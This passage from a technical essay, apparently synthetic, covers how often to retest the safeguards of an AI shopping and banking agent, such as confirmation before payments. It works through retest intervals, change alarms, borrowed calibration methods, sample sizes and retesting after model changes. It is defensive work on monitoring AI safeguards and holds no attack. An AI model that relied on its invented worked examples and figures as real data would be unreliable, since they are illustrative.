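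A tester with a flexible budget can also calculate the interval directly. Let c be the cost of one retest and H the expected harm per month while an invalid result goes unnoticed. If the interval is short compared with the half-life, the result is invalid for about λT/2 of the time on average. The total monthly cost is then c/T + HλT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c / (Hλ))

If the half-life is 18 months, a retest costs $5, and the harm is $20 a month, the best interval is about 3.6 months. If the harm is $2,000 a month, the best interval is 11 days, so a hundred times the harm justifies ten times as many retests. H is hard to estimate, but because the interval depends on its square root, an estimate that is off by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two.

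### Signals that bring a retest forward

A tester doesn't have to rely on the calendar alone. Sitemaps, replayed visits and alarms on a button's label can all suggest that a site has changed, but each misses some changes and raises false alarms. Busa-Fekete and colleagues worked out how a crawler should use such signals. If an alarm is correct with probability q, and changes without an alarm occur at the rate α, the probability that nothing has changed after time t and n alarms is

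e^(−αt) × (1 − q)^n

Each alarm lowers this probability as much as an extra wait of −ln(1 − q)/α would. The crawler adds these extra waits to the time that has passed and visits the page when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose a test case at the imaginary T-shirt shop becomes invalid at a rate of 0.05 per month, and the tester wants to rerun it when the chance that it is still valid falls to 95%. Without any signals, the tester would rerun it every 31 days. Now suppose an alarm catches half of the changes that matter, leaving α = 0.025 per month undetected, but is correct only one time in 50. Each alarm then counts as 25 days of waiting. If none goes off, the tester can wait 62 days. One alarm moves the retest to day 38, and two move it to day 13. If that day has already passed when the alarm goes off, the tester reruns the case the same day. After a third alarm, the case is due at once.

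Such a poor alarm saves almost no work, because false alarms bring the average interval between retests back to little more than 31 days. It does, however, move retests closer to real changes. If one alarm in ten is correct, a single alarm is enough to trigger a retest, and the average interval rises to 49 days.

The tester can estimate q by counting how many alarms come with a changed test result. Treating every alarm as correct would be a mistake. In simulations by Busa-Fekete's team, a crawler that did so performed worse as the number of pages grew, because it wasted visits on pages with many false alarms.

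### How laboratories schedule calibration

Scales, thermometers and pressure gauges also become less accurate in the time after a test, and laboratories have decades of experience deciding when to recalibrate them. ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), from the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology, describes five methods. The current edition, OIML (2022), keeps all five and rates them. The last column of the table shows how each method might apply to a safeguard test.

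| Method | Reliability | Effort | Counterpart for a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase: lengthen the interval after a good result, shorten it after a bad one | Medium | Low | Adjust each site's interval after every retest |
| Control chart: plot results over time and calculate the drift | High | High | Plot validity for each kind of site |
| Time in use: count hours of operation | Medium | Medium | None, since sites change whether or not the agent visits |
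| "Black box": check a few critical values often, recalibrate if one is off | High | Low | Check the payment button daily, run the full test if it has changed |
| Other statistics: analyse groups of similar instruments | Medium | High | Pool sites with the same checkout provider |

OIML advises against fixed intervals unless a standard requires them, and recommends calibrating new equipment more often at first. Both recommendations suit safeguard tests, because the first interval is mostly a guess. A maximum interval also makes sense. NIST's *GMP 11 Calibration Intervals* (2019), a US guide, allows weights and measures laboratories at most ten years between calibrations unless they carry out an exceptional analysis. The limit for websites should be far shorter, perhaps three months for anything that involves money.

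The staircase method is simple, but the size of its steps determines what share of retests pass. If a tester lengthens the interval by 10% after each pass and halves it after each failure, the interval settles where these changes balance, with 88% of retests passing. To settle at 95%, the tester would have to lengthen it by only 3.7% after each pass. According to *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, statisticians and engineers who examined calibration in the late 1960s and early 1970s concluded that algorithmic methods could not control the share of instruments in tolerance. They began to set a target for that share and calculate intervals from past records.

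The comparison with instruments has two limits. First, OIML's definition of instrumental drift excludes changes in the thing being measured, and a website is part of what a safeguard test measures. Second, a gauge tends to drift gradually. The 2007 guidelines suggest lengthening the interval if the error is within, for example, 80% of the permitted maximum, so a larger error can serve as a warning. A safeguard may stop asking for confirmation without any such warning. Running each case several times can give a rough one, since an agent that used to ask ten times out of ten and now asks eight times has probably become less reliable.

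Retesting a safeguard only reveals a fault, which the developer still has to repair, whereas a calibration laboratory can often adjust a faulty instrument on the spot. Two shops with the same checkout provider can also easily go wrong on the same day, which seldom happens to two gauges in different laboratories.

The black box is probably the most useful idea to borrow. But a safeguard, like an instrument, can fail in a way that the quick check doesn't cover.

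### How many cases to run

Even a well-timed retest can miss a decline if it has too few cases. Suppose a safeguard worked in 95% of cases last time and now works in 90%, so its failure rate has doubled. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 430 independent cases in each round:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

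If each site has two cases with a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to about 650. With ten cases per site, it is nearly 2,400.

Using the same cases in both rounds reduces the number needed, but how much depends on how often results change by chance. If they never do, about 155 cases are enough. If 12% of the cases give a different result in the second round, some of them by chance, the tester needs about 370.

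A small team can test whether the safeguard is still fairly good, which is easier than testing whether it has become worse. If 59 independent cases all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, though the safeguard may still have become worse.

The tester can run all the cases at once every 26 weeks or run a few every week. With 430 cases, the weekly sample would be about 17. Both methods take 13 weeks on average to find a change that affects one case. But if a large checkout provider changes its payment step and 30% of the cases become invalid, the next weekly sample will probably include about five of them, while a full retest would still take 13 weeks on average to find the problem. The weekly sample is poor at detecting a slow decline, because a fall from 95% to 90% adds only about one failure a week, and the tester has to combine many weeks of results to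 see it.

Rotation also keeps expected validity close to its average, because the results vary in age. With full retests, all results age together, so validity falls from 100% to its lowest point before each retest. If the half-life is one year, the tester can keep expected validity at 95% by rerunning each case every 54 days, which is half the work of a full retest every 27 days. The oldest results will be only about 90% likely to be valid, so cases with the greatest possible harm should still be rerun more often.

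### New models

Models change as well as websites. OpenAI's safeguard results from April 2026 were for GPT-5.5, and by September the company had two newer models. Suppose a developer chooses among several companies' models and adopts a new one every two weeks. For a safeguard that reads a shop's pages afresh and has a half-life of 18 months, website changes alone would require a retest every 40 days, so the developer would need to retest sooner, when it adopted the next model. An exact-path rule with a half-life of three months would still need a retest every week because of website changes.

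How much testing has to be repeated after a model change depends on the safeguard. If the agent itself decides when to ask for confirmation, the tester has to repeat every case. A separate classifier doesn't change with the agent's model, but its input may, because the new agent may describe its actions differently or take another route. A list of blocked addresses works as before. New instructions or a new confirmation policy can affect the results as much as a new model.

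When a new model arrives, the tester should run the old and new models on the same day. If only the new model fails a case, repeated runs can show whether the model is the cause. If both fail a case that the old model used to pass, the site has probably changed. Comparing the new model's results today with results from three months ago would mix up the effects of the new model with those of changes to the site.

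A developer can retest less often by staying with one version of a model, at least until the provider withdraws it. This may be worthwhile for an agent that handles money, because each new model the developer skips avoids a full retest.

### A schedule for three kinds of site

Suppose a company's agent works on the sites of 60 shops, 20 banks and 20 public agencies, with two test cases per site, or 200 in total. All the safeguards read the page afresh, and the company has no records of its own yet, so it starts from the lower end of the half-life estimates in the previous section. It accepts an average validity of 95% for shops and government forms, but wants 99% for banks because transfers are hard to reverse.

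| | Shops | Banks | Government forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Assumed half-life | 9 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Target for average validity | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Rerun each case every | 41 days | 16 days | 54 days |
| Cases per week | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Extra retests | After a change at a checkout provider | After a failed daily check | On the day a new form appears |

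This comes to about 43 cases a week, or about seven hours of work if a person spends ten minutes on each. Running full retests often enough to keep validity from ever falling below the same targets would take about 87 cases a week.

Banks change more slowly than shops in this example, but the company retests their cases more than twice as often because their target is stricter. Even so, there is about a 33% chance in each 16-day cycle that the result for at least one of the 20 banks becomes invalid. The company therefore adds a daily check. A program logs in to a test account at each bank, goes as far as the last step of a transfer, and compares the steps and labels with the previous day's. Any difference triggers a full run of that bank's cases.

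When a new tax form appears, the company runs all the cases for it the same day and keeps the agent from submitting the form until the cases pass.

After two cycles, or 82 days, the company has done 240 reruns of its shop cases. If five results had become invalid, the estimated half-life would be 44 months, but the 95% interval would start at 19 months, or at about 16 if the two cases on each shop have a correlation of 0.5. With a half-life of 16 months, the company could wait 73 days between reruns. A cautious next step would be to lengthen the wait from 41 days to 60 and recalculate the 95% interval after two more cycles.

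Suppose the bank cases show no invalid results in the first 90 days. A record without failures rules out half-lives shorter than about 0.23 × N days at the 5% level, where N is the total number of days observed across all independent cases. With 40 independent cases, the lower limit on the half-life would be 27 months, which would justify a longer interval. But if the two cases on each bank always fail together, there are only 20 independent cases and the limit is 14 months, less than the 18 months the company assumed. The company should therefore keep the 16-day interval for now. After half a year without a failure, the limit would be 27 months even if the paired cases always fail together, and the company could rerun each bank case every 24 days.

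A new model requires 400 runs, because the company tests the old and new versions side by side. Adopting a model every two weeks would mean 200 runs a week, almost five times as many as the website changes require. Adopting one per quarter would mean about 31 a week. The company could still try each release on the 40 bank cases and, if it passes, put it on the list for the next full comparison.
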